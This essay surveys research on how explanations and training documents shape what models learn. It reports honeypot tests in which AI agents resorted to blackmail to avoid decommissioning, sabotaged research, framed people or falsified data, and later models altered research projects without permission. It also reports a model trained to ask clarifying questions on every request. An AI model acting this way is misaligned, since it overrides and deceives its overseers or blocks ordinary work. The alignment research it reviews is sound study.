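In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train small agents to find the odd one out among a few objects in a virtual room. In training, the right object was the only one of its colour, the only one of its shape and the only one with its texture, so the rewards were consistent with three different tasks. In the test rooms, one object had the unique colour, another the unique shape and a third the unique texture, so the agent's choice showed which task it had learned.

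Agents trained on rewards alone favoured colour. Other agents also received explanations that mentioned only one of three features, either colour, shape or texture. They followed that feature in more than 85 percent of test choices, whichever one it was. The rewards favoured none of the three, so the explanations must have made the difference.

The agents had to produce the explanations rather than read them. After a wrong choice, for example, the network had to generate a sentence naming the features the object shared with others. Training on errors in these sentences adjusted the same internal representations that guided the agent's behaviour, so learning to talk about texture also made texture easier to act on. Supplying the explanations as inputs did not help, probably because an agent can ignore an input. In related tasks, explanations taken at random from other rooms were useless. Training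 the network to reconstruct the whole image was no substitute either, although an image contains more information than any sentence. The content of the explanations therefore mattered, but the agents started with no language and needed a great many repetitions of similar sentences.

Explanations can also fail to separate two features. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) had a language model classify sequences of 20 numbers by whether one number, such as 80, appeared more often than another, such as 40. A code at the start of each sequence determined two pairs of numbers that might matter, and a 1 or 2 after the code determined which pair did. Each explanation gave the code and all four numbers, and the model could look up explanations from earlier sequences. With 5,000 training examples spread over 500 codes, the explanations raised accuracy from below 65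 percent to over 98 percent. Training on 50,000 examples without explanations reached only 87 percent, so the explanations helped more than 45,000 extra examples. When there were only a few codes, and so hundreds of examples of each, the model learned the pairs without explanations, and adding them did not help.

Hase and Bansal then made the two pairs agree throughout training, as the sender and link almost always do in the filter's mail. Accuracy on test data where the pairs could disagree was only about 75 percent, even when the explanation listed just the pair that mattered. That shorter explanation failed even when the pairs varied independently in training, because it only added two numbers to the end of a sequence, and the model had not learned that these were the numbers to count. Looking up explanations also brought no improvement on three existing datasets with explanations written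 by people.

### Ten thousand refusals

The most prominent recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported in 2025 that models from many developers sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional tests. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they offer the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. In one scenario, an AI agent with access to company email learns that an employee plans to decommission it and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of its later work, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 percent of the time.

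In the full report *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the problem mainly to gaps in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model did not use tools to act by itself. They think the model fell back on expectations from its original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs. In one test, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

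They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often, on average, it misbehaved in three kinds of honeypot: blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime. Dataset sizes are in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| none | (none) | 22% |
| an AI declines honeypots like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
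| the same, with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| the same, with more ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| an AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first dataset contained about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did the right thing in situations much like the test. For the second, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt while the model wrote its responses, then removed the instruction before training. In the most effective version, they asked the AI to weigh its role carefully, be open about its uncertainty, object loudly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. In the resulting responses, the AI discussed its values as well as behaving well. The model's private reasoning was switched off, so all this reasoning was in the visible response.

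In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why the decision belongs to people who know the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Because these conversations are very different from the test, the low rate of misbehaviour on it is more likely to carry over to other situations. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated assessment, which supports this.

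### Was it the reasons?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training a model on reasons matters more than training it on actions. Their results show that a model learns far more from some examples of good conduct than from others, but the better examples differed in other ways besides their reasons, so the results don't isolate the effect of the reasons.

The full report includes an excerpt from each kind of honeypot transcript, and in both the AI refuses to misbehave, though the scenarios differ. In the plain response, it declines to sabotage a rival system and already gives a reason, that sabotage would compromise its integrity and might create new risks. In the response written under the added instruction, it declines to falsify performance data, lists more obligations, and plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. An instruction to be transparent and defer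 to people changes what an AI does as well as how it explains itself. The short account describes the better data as rewritten responses, which suggests a smaller change than writing new ones, as the full report describes.

The advice data raise a similar doubt. Claude first wrote each response under a prompt that encouraged answers in line with its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. It then rewrote the response with the relevant part of the constitution in view. The model trained on the rewritten responses misbehaved 1 percent of the time. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training. Advice nearly always comes with some reasons, so including reasons was apparently not enough. The rewriting may have supplied better reasons, better advice or both. Skipping a similar revision of the users'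 questions raised misbehaviour only to 2 percent.

The amount of data does not explain the gap between plain and reasoned refusals. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results. But the transcripts still differ in how much information they contain. Every plain refusal shows much the same thing, that the AI declines, while a page of good advice contains many separate judgements about what matters. The advice data used 28 times fewer tokens than the largest honeypot dataset, but that ratio doesn't measure how many examples an explanation can replace. Calculating that would require knowing how many plain refusals it takes to bring misbehaviour down to 3 percent, which Kutasov and colleagues do not report.

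Three kinds of honeypot are also a narrow test. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original evaluation, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios built to resemble it. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran new simulations designed to find failures, in which later Claude models sometimes blocked or altered a research project without permission, although they told the team.

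Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work. Reasons may help a model identify the rule behind an example, as explanations did for Lampinen's agents. Or text written in the voice of a thoughtful, scrupulous character may make the model more like that character in general, whatever reasons the text gives. Variety also helps without any reasons. In another experiment, honeypot scores improved faster when the researchers added descriptions of unused tools and more varied background instructions to reinforcement learning on harmful requests.

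A more decisive experiment would keep the actions the same and change only the reasons, training one group of models on reasons for one rule and another group on reasons for a different rule. Lampinen and colleagues did this with three visual features. The closest equivalent so far for a large language model uses documents that describe the intended conduct.

### Teaching a character through documents

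Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution before any training on conversations. Claude wrote these in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and the researchers added fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The model learns about the intended character much as it learned about everything else in its training text. Training on a large collection that emphasised stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the documents did not target blackmail or the other honeypots.

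Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries or dealt with criticism, so they were partly explanations and partly third-person demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

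The researchers also turned each document into a question from a user and an answer from the assistant. Models trained on these conversations recalled the constitution less accurately than models trained on the documents, and made up more details about it. The gap was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The proposed reason for the worse recall is that models acquire most of their knowledge from documents, while conversations mainly teach them how to respond. A model that sees an assistant state unfamiliar facts may learn that assistants invent things.

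The gains also survived further training. The researchers applied the same reinforcement learning for harmless behaviour to four versions of a smaller model, three of which had been trained on the documents. The versions that started out better aligned remained better aligned than the others. But this training rewarded the kind of behaviour the documents described, so it was an easy test of whether the gains would last.

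### Results from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found much less benefit. One model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another on documents about AIs that choose badly, and a third skipped this stage, which comes between a model's original training and its later stages and is often called midtraining. The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. All three models then learned to reason about mathematics, code and similar problems, with no safety training.

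On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were small. On more realistic conversations, models trained on either set of documents scored at least as well as the baseline, and on one test the model trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. On agentic tests, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment failures of any kind may make the subject more salient to a model. If so, the gains came from the documents' topic rather than the conduct they recommended.

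OpenAI's result doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's. OpenAI used a single existing set of documents about fictional scenarios, while Anthropic used documents that described one character in detail, then trained on conversations. But OpenAI's result does show that 340 million tokens of stories in which AIs give good reasons for good choices may have little lasting effect by themselves.

A partial replication had more success. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, from June 2026, describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its intended traits and on advice-style conversations that show them. The conversations improved results on all four safety tests, which involved unfamiliar situations such as long arguments and tool use. The documents helped on most of the tests but took many weeks to get right. As in Anthropic's work, having a model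 critique and rewrite each response seemed to be the most important step. Google DeepMind did not compare responses with and without reasons, so the replication is stronger evidence for the method as a whole than for the role of reasons.

One of its failures is a clear case of a rival task. The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they trained it on unclear requests followed by sensible questions. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the request was "What is 1+1?" The rule "always ask" fit the training examples as well as the intended rule did. The team also found that early models could list their intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

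### The same examples with different documents

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the decisive experiment by giving every model the same examples and changing only the documents. The models played clerks who assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. A clerk could choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that never mentions price. For instance, the charter requires a crew to have enough skill and any required specialty, and it gives priority to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year.

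Some models trained on manuals, audits, newspaper articles and other documents about clerks who follow the charter. Others trained on matching documents about clerks who seek profit. All of them then saw 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the charter's choice. In the test, the two rules favoured different crews, and the charter's cost about 1.5 times as much on average. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters:

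| Documents describe | Rule the model should follow | All examples fit both rules | 2% of examples fit only the other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| clerks who follow the charter | charter | 90% | 13% |
| clerks who seek profit | cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

The documents determined which rule the model learned when the examples were purely ambiguous. This extends Lampinen and colleagues' result from small agents to a large language model, and from single features to a set of rules.

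The last column shows that the model's preference reversed, despite 190 million tokens of documents, when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that fit only the rival rule. They take this as evidence that the effect of such documents is fragile. However, an ideal learner might well have switched too, because after the change the profit rule fits all 8,192 examples, while the charter gets 164 of them wrong. The replaced examples make up 2 percent of the total, the same proportion of training levels that had to be changed to correct the agent in CoinRun.

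Developers still can't expect to keep every bad example out of their training data. Asking the model would not reveal the damage, because the clerk that had switched to pursuing profit described and endorsed the charter about as readily as the one that still followed it.

Baines and colleagues also checked an earlier method called model spec midtraining, in which a model trains on documents about its intended values before it sees examples of good conduct. They retested the published models on honeypots like Anthropic's and measured these rates of misbehaviour:

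| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| neither documents nor examples of good conduct | 67% | 51% |
| examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| documents, then the same examples | 3% | 11% |

The documents made a large difference to one model and little to the other, for which the examples alone were nearly enough. When Baines and colleagues trained their own version of Qwen2.5 with 2 percent of the examples replaced by bad conduct, misbehaviour rose from 6 to 31 percent. The documents still gave some protection, since misbehaviour was 65 percent without them. With 20 percent bad examples, misbehaviour was back to 67 percent.

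### Do the documents change how a model reads its examples?

Documents might push a model towards a trait whatever examples follow, or they might change what it learns from those examples. To tell these apart, Baines and colleagues calculated how much more the documents do when examples follow them. If T is how strongly a model shows a trait, the quantity is

[T(documents, examples) − T(examples only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

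The interaction between documents and examples is zero if the documents have the same effect with or without the examples. It is positive if the examples increase the trait more in a model trained on the documents than in one that wasn't.

The test used a small experiment from the work on model spec midtraining. Documents linked a fondness for cream cheese either to affordability or to America, and the examples showed only the fondness. The experiment tested whether the model would then favour affordable or American things more generally. Across six models and two traits, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no reliable effect. The effects also differed between models. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, Mistral-Nemo had an interaction of 0.20 for affordability and almost none for America, while Llama had 0.16 for America and none for affordability.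 Documents can therefore change what a model learns from the same examples, but nobody can yet predict when they will do so in models of this size.

### Rules that appear only in the documents

An explanation is most useful when it covers cases that no example shows. Baines and colleagues tested this with examples that followed the charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. The other two appeared only in the documents. Models learned the five demonstrated clauses perfectly, with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in the smaller Gemma 3 27B.

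Even these gains depended partly on examples, because many of the documents worked through particular cases. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for those two clauses with general descriptions of equal length, the documents helped less. Descriptions alone still helped, but much less than being told the rule might help a human reader.

Examples that leave out a rule can even weaken what the documents taught about it. In another experiment, models trained on documents about an imaginary programming language, "Python 4", with eight unusual rules, and then on programs that used only four of them. On problems designed to require the other four rules, the largest model applied them about 75 percent of the time before training on the programs and about 50 percent afterwards. One possible reason is that a thousand programs without a certain feature look like evidence that programmers don't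 use it.

Replacing the examples with reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' effect on the dispatch task. When Gemma 4 26B learned from ambiguous examples, training on the charter documents raised its rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points. When it learned from ambiguous rewards instead, without written reasoning, the increase was only 8 points, and it usually chose the cheapest crew. Anthropic's gains lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded the intended conduct, whereas these rewards did not distinguish following the charter from seeking profit. A version that reasoned before answering still often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheaper one.

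## When does an explanation still leave the task open?

An explanation rules out rival tasks only if the learner understands the words as the teacher meant them. According to a well-known philosophical argument, no further words can guarantee this. That argument builds on a simpler one about examples.

### Green, grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green before a certain date and blue from then on. If the date is still to come, every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but the two words give different predictions for later emeralds. Goodman held that any data would support any prediction unless some test separated lawlike generalisations from the rest. He gave only examples, and *The General Form Of The New Riddle Of Induction* (Becker, 1977) supplied the general argument. The message filter allows similar rules. Given fifty labelled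 messages, someone could choose any outputs for all the others and invent a word for the messages that end up flagged. The rule "Flag a message if this word applies" would then fit all fifty labels, whatever outputs were chosen for the other messages.

Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, because people have used it in many more past predictions. Entrenchment amounts to a prior, which helps a teacher only if the learner shares it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before the date and green afterwards) would find "green" the odd word, since it means grue before the date and bleen afterwards.

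In 1982 Saul Kripke, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, extended the problem to rules stated in words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that this person has always used "plus" to mean "quus", a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the person's past sums fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer. The sceptic allows the person perfect memory and full access to their own mind, so the question is whether any fact settles which function they meant, rather than whether they could know it.

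Replying that the person learned a rule, not a list of sums, doesn't answer the sceptic, who can reinterpret the words of the rule. Suppose the rule for adding two numbers is to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The person has counted only finitely many heaps, so the sceptic can say that "count" meant "quount", which gives 5 for any heap made from two others if one of them had 57 or more marbles. A definition of "count" would need more words, and the sceptic can reinterpret those too, so the explanations never come to an end.

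The same problem arises with a more ordinary instruction, "flag if the sender is unknown". It is unclear whether a friend who writes from a new address counts as unknown. The owner might explain that "unknown" means "not in the address book", but then someone has to decide whether the company directory is part of the address book.

One response is that to mean addition is to be disposed to answer with the sum. Kripke's sceptic replies that people have dispositions only for numbers they can handle, so quus could differ from addition beyond those. A second objection is that a meaning is supposed to determine which answers are correct, while a disposition determines which answers people will give. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit still means addition. Philosophers still argue over the second objection, and some hold that meaning something is a basic fact that needs no further explanation.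 According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the conclusion of the sceptical argument is that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life can determine what the speaker means. Kripke called the idea that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and looked for a way to keep talking about meaning without such facts.

A teacher can leave much of this unresolved. The sceptic doesn't predict that anyone will answer 5, and people who learned addition from different sums continue in the same way. Shared concepts and dispositions stop the regress in practice, as long as they lead teacher and learner to treat the cases that come up in the same way. The sceptic is still right that words alone aren't enough to stop it. An explanation leaves the task open when teacher and learner are disposed to treat a case differently, or when the teacher has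 never considered the case, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

### What instructions leave out

Short instructions leave a lot open. In *AmbigNLG*, Niwa and Iso (2024) studied instructions for writing tasks, such as one that asked for a summary without giving its length, style or main points. They count an instruction as ambiguous if it allows more outputs than the user wants. They analysed 100 instructions by hand and identified six common types of gap, then built a dataset of 2,500 cases with sentences that fill the gaps. The shares below are for the 2,000 cases they used for evaluation.

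| What the instruction leaves open | Example of a sentence that fills the gap | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| words to include | include "global warming" | 38.6% |
| background | the main causes are natural phenomena and human activities | 34.6% |
| main subject | discuss the impact of human activities | 27.7% |
| length | answer with 10 to 20 words | 18.5% |
| structure | start with a definition, then give the causes | 5.9% |
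| style | write persuasively | 1.6% |

About three-quarters of the cases had at least one gap, and about 35 percent had several. Adding the missing sentences raised GPT-3.5's score for overlap with a reference text by 15 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.5 points for a general sentence of "additional information". Part of this gain comes from how the sentences were written and selected. The model that wrote them could see the reference text, and Niwa and Iso kept only those that brought GPT-4's output significantly closer to it. A real user might also be happy with many texts other than the reference.

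Developers usually write longer prompts, but these also have gaps. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. A travel adviser, for example, might need to remind users about visas. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements, and the researchers checked the outputs against all 20. On average, models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out.

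The models often guessed unstated requirements correctly, and in 41.1 percent of cases they met the requirement at least 98 percent of the time. That share was 70.7 percent for requirements about format but only 22.9 percent for those that apply in special circumstances, such as a warning about bad weather. Models seem to fill gaps with what most users want, so they do worst in unusual cases, which developers are also most likely to overlook.

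Models that guessed unstated requirements correctly also sometimes stopped doing so after an update. When Yang and colleagues switched between versions of the same model, performance on 5.9 percent of unstated requirements fell by more than 20 points, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made its outputs 48 percent less likely to be easy to skim, because the new version resolved an ambiguity in the same prompt differently.

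Stating every requirement caused another problem, because the models followed each one less reliably. They met 98.7 percent of requirements when a prompt stated only one, but with 19 in the prompt the figure fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Some requirements conflicted, and the models seemed to miss others. Automatically searching for the best subset of requirements to state improved Llama's average by 3.8 percent, with prompts a little over half as long. These models date from 2024, and newer ones can probably follow more requirements at once. But if a prompt allows two reasonable behaviours, the one the developer wants can't be inferred from the prompt, whichever model is used.

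### When principles conflict

Some AI companies write long specifications of how their models should behave, and the principles in them can conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. They also produced versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. In one scenario, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural customers less than rich urban ones, which sets social equity against business effectiveness.

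Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). Disagreement was measured as the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever of the two values divided the models more. Of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 produced a significant difference between at least two models, and more than 70,000 divided most of them. On the pricing question, Claude Opus 4 argued for equity and GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

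Companies want different things from their models, so disagreement between companies is weak evidence about any one document. A better test used five OpenAI models and OpenAI's published specification for them. Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 (itself one of the five), decided by majority vote whether each answer complied with the specification. An answer "fails" in this table if the judges found it non-compliant or couldn't tell.

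| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five models pass | Some fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| all scenarios | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| those that divided the twelve models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| those that divided the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues take the last column as a sign of faults in the specification, because if five very different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could pass. They found real contradictions among these cases. Under one principle, models should assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict risky information. When a request could come from either a legitimate researcher or someone dangerous, answering and refusing each break a principle. But even among the scenarios that divided OpenAI's models, at least one answer passed in about 95 percent, so most of the disagreement is not evidence of a contradiction.

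A specification can be too coarse to distinguish between different responses. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused. Some offered other safety advice and others offered nothing else, but all the answers passed.

The judges also disagreed about what the specification meant. Any two of them agreed on 68 to 77 percent of answers, and agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The judge o3 found no false statements in it, but Claude 4 Sonnet said that leaving out established theories broke the requirement to be factually accurate. The judges had all read the full document and still differed on whether "accurate" covers omissions, which is the kind of question Kripke's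 regress predicts.

Zhang and colleagues designed the scenarios to cause conflict, so these rates don't show how often the specification fails in ordinary use. They also note that the values came from Claude's conversations, that Claude models did much of the scoring, and that differences in training other than the specification could explain some of the disagreement.

### Eight readings and three questions

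A learner that notices a gap can ask about it. Suppose the filter's owner says "flag messages from unknown senders" and leaves three points open. The sender might be a friend with a new address, a colleague who has never written before, or a newsletter the owner signed up for. Each could count as unknown or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible readings. Three yes/no questions settle which one the owner means:

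| Does this sender count as unknown? | Owner's answer | Readings left |
|---|---|---|
| a friend with a new address | yes | 4 |
| a colleague who has never written before | no | 2 |
| a newsletter the owner signed up for | no | 1 |

The learner could instead describe one complete reading and ask whether it is right. A "no" would then eliminate only one of the eight, and the learner might need seven questions. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, prove the general point. If the remaining tasks are equally likely and answer k fits a share pₖ of them, a question is expected to provide

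−Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

bits of information. For a given number of possible answers, this is highest when the answers divide the tasks evenly. Splitting eight readings four and four yields 1 bit, two and six yields 0.81, and one and seven yields 0.54. "Which of these eight do you mean?" would yield all 3 bits at once, but the owner would have to study eight readings to answer it.

### When the learner can ask only for labels

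If the learner can ask only how the filter treats particular inputs, there may be no question that splits the remaining rules evenly. In the earlier class of a million rules that each flag a different single input, a teacher needs only one example, but a learner that asks about one input at a time may get the answer "pass" 999,999 times before it knows the rule. If it can ask questions in words, such as "is the flagged input in the first half of the list?", 20 questions are enough, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

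The *extended teaching dimension* (XTD) measures this difficulty. *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (Beros, Gao and Zilles, 2016) defines it, crediting Hegedüs. For every possible labelling of the inputs, including those that match no rule in the class, there is a smallest set of inputs on which at most one rule in the class agrees with the labelling. XTD is the size of that set for the labelling that needs the most inputs. In the example, that labelling is "flag nothing", which isn't in the class but raises XTD to 999,999, while the ordinary teaching dimension is 1.

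Labellings outside the class matter because the learner, unlike a teacher, can't choose inputs with informative answers. For a finite class C, the number of labels needed in the worst case satisfies

XTD(C) ≤ labels needed ≤ XTD(C) × log₂|C|

The lower limit holds because, if the answers follow the hardest labelling, at least two rules still fit after fewer than XTD answers. For the upper limit, the learner works out which label most of the remaining rules give to each input, and can test this majority labelling with at most XTD inputs. If an answer contradicts it, at least half of the remaining rules drop out, and if no answer does, at most one rule is left.

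Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, find the same contrast for learners that may end up slightly wrong. Choosing the questions helps greatly when the filter flags everything above a cut-off, because each answer can halve the range where the cut-off could be. It hardly helps in the worst case when the filter flags a short interval that could be anywhere, because the learner may search for a long time before it finds a flagged input.

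### Models that choose what to ask

In *active learning*, the learner picks which inputs a person should label. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested whether this resolves task ambiguity. They trained a model on a few labelled examples, had it request labels for the inputs it was least confident about, and repeated the process. In one dataset, 95 percent of landbirds appeared on land and 95 percent of waterbirds on water, so a model could learn to classify the background instead of the bird. The test images did not have this pattern.

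| Task | Accuracy gain over random examples | Reduction in labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| landbird or waterbird | 11 points | 5 times |
| animal species in photos from wildlife cameras | 9 points | 1.8 times |
| whether a photo contains a person | 2 points | 1.6 times |
| star rating of a product review | 1 point | 1.3 times |

The pretrained models selected pictures of birds on the wrong background far more often than chance would produce, although their instructions never identified backgrounds as a problem. Image models without pretraining gained nothing from selecting their own examples, or did worse. Tamkin and colleagues found that pretraining had made bird type and background much easier to tell apart in the model's internal representations. *Plex* (2022) reports a similar advantage for large pretrained models on four other image datasets. In all these experiments, though, the model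 could select only from a fixed collection. If every waterbird had appeared on water and every landbird on land, no available picture could have shown whether the task was to classify the bird or the background.

A language model can write its own questions. In the method that Kobalczyk and colleagues tested, the model generates possible solutions to an ambiguous task and a few possible questions. It then works out which answer to each question fits each solution, and asks the question whose answers divide the solutions most evenly.

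One of their programming problems asks for a function that removes all numbers occurring more than once from a list. Given [4, 4, 3, 5, 5], it could return [4, 3, 5] or just [3]. Both readings fit the instruction, and one example settles the matter. On 47 harder problems, GPT-4o-mini's programs were correct about 35 percent of the time before any questions. After four questions, accuracy was as follows:

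| What the user has to do | Model asks its first idea | Model picks the most even split |
|---|---|---|
| confirm or reject a proposed test | 62.9% | 75.3% |
| give the right output for an input | 75.1% | 87.2% |

Some of this gain comes from removing bugs rather than misreadings, because the method discards programs that fail the tests it has collected and a correct program stood in for the user. The comparison between columns is more informative because both methods asked the same number of questions.

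In a guessing game about animals, the method also beat asking the first question the model produced. It did worse when it weighted the candidate animals by the model's own probabilities instead of treating them as equally likely. The 15 animals included a pangolin and an emperor scorpion, so favoring familiar animals was bound to mislead, but the same weighting would also work against a user with unusual wishes. The method's advantage was often smaller for more capable models, and current models may need less help to ask good questions.

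### Questions that nobody asks

The method can't find a gap that all its candidate solutions share. If every program the model generates treats repeated numbers the same way, a question about them seems uninformative, so the method won't select it. The three questions about unknown senders likewise don't cover a friend whose account has been hacked. A learner that considers only the eight readings will treat the task as settled, just as a robot can pass a test that covers only the features its designers listed.

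Learners also have to recognise when to ask. Without examples, three of the four models that Niwa and Iso tested labelled nearly every instruction as having every type of ambiguity on the list. A user would soon tire of an assistant that asked about all of them. When people could choose from clarifications that GPT-3.5 suggested, the outputs moved closer to the reference texts, with overlap rising from 0.165 to 0.217 on a scale from 0 to 1. But these people were choosing clarifications to match the reference text, so they knew exactly what they wanted.

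A learner can ask the user what an explanation meant, but the answer may not settle the task. Users can answer a question only if they understand it, and a teacher who can't see the colours of the objects can't say whether colour matters. Users may also give a wrong answer, which the learner should treat like any other unreliable explanation. Sometimes the user understands the question but has never thought about it. Someone who wrote a filter for "unknown senders" may have had no view about hacked accounts, so the question can't uncover what they meant, and they have to decide.
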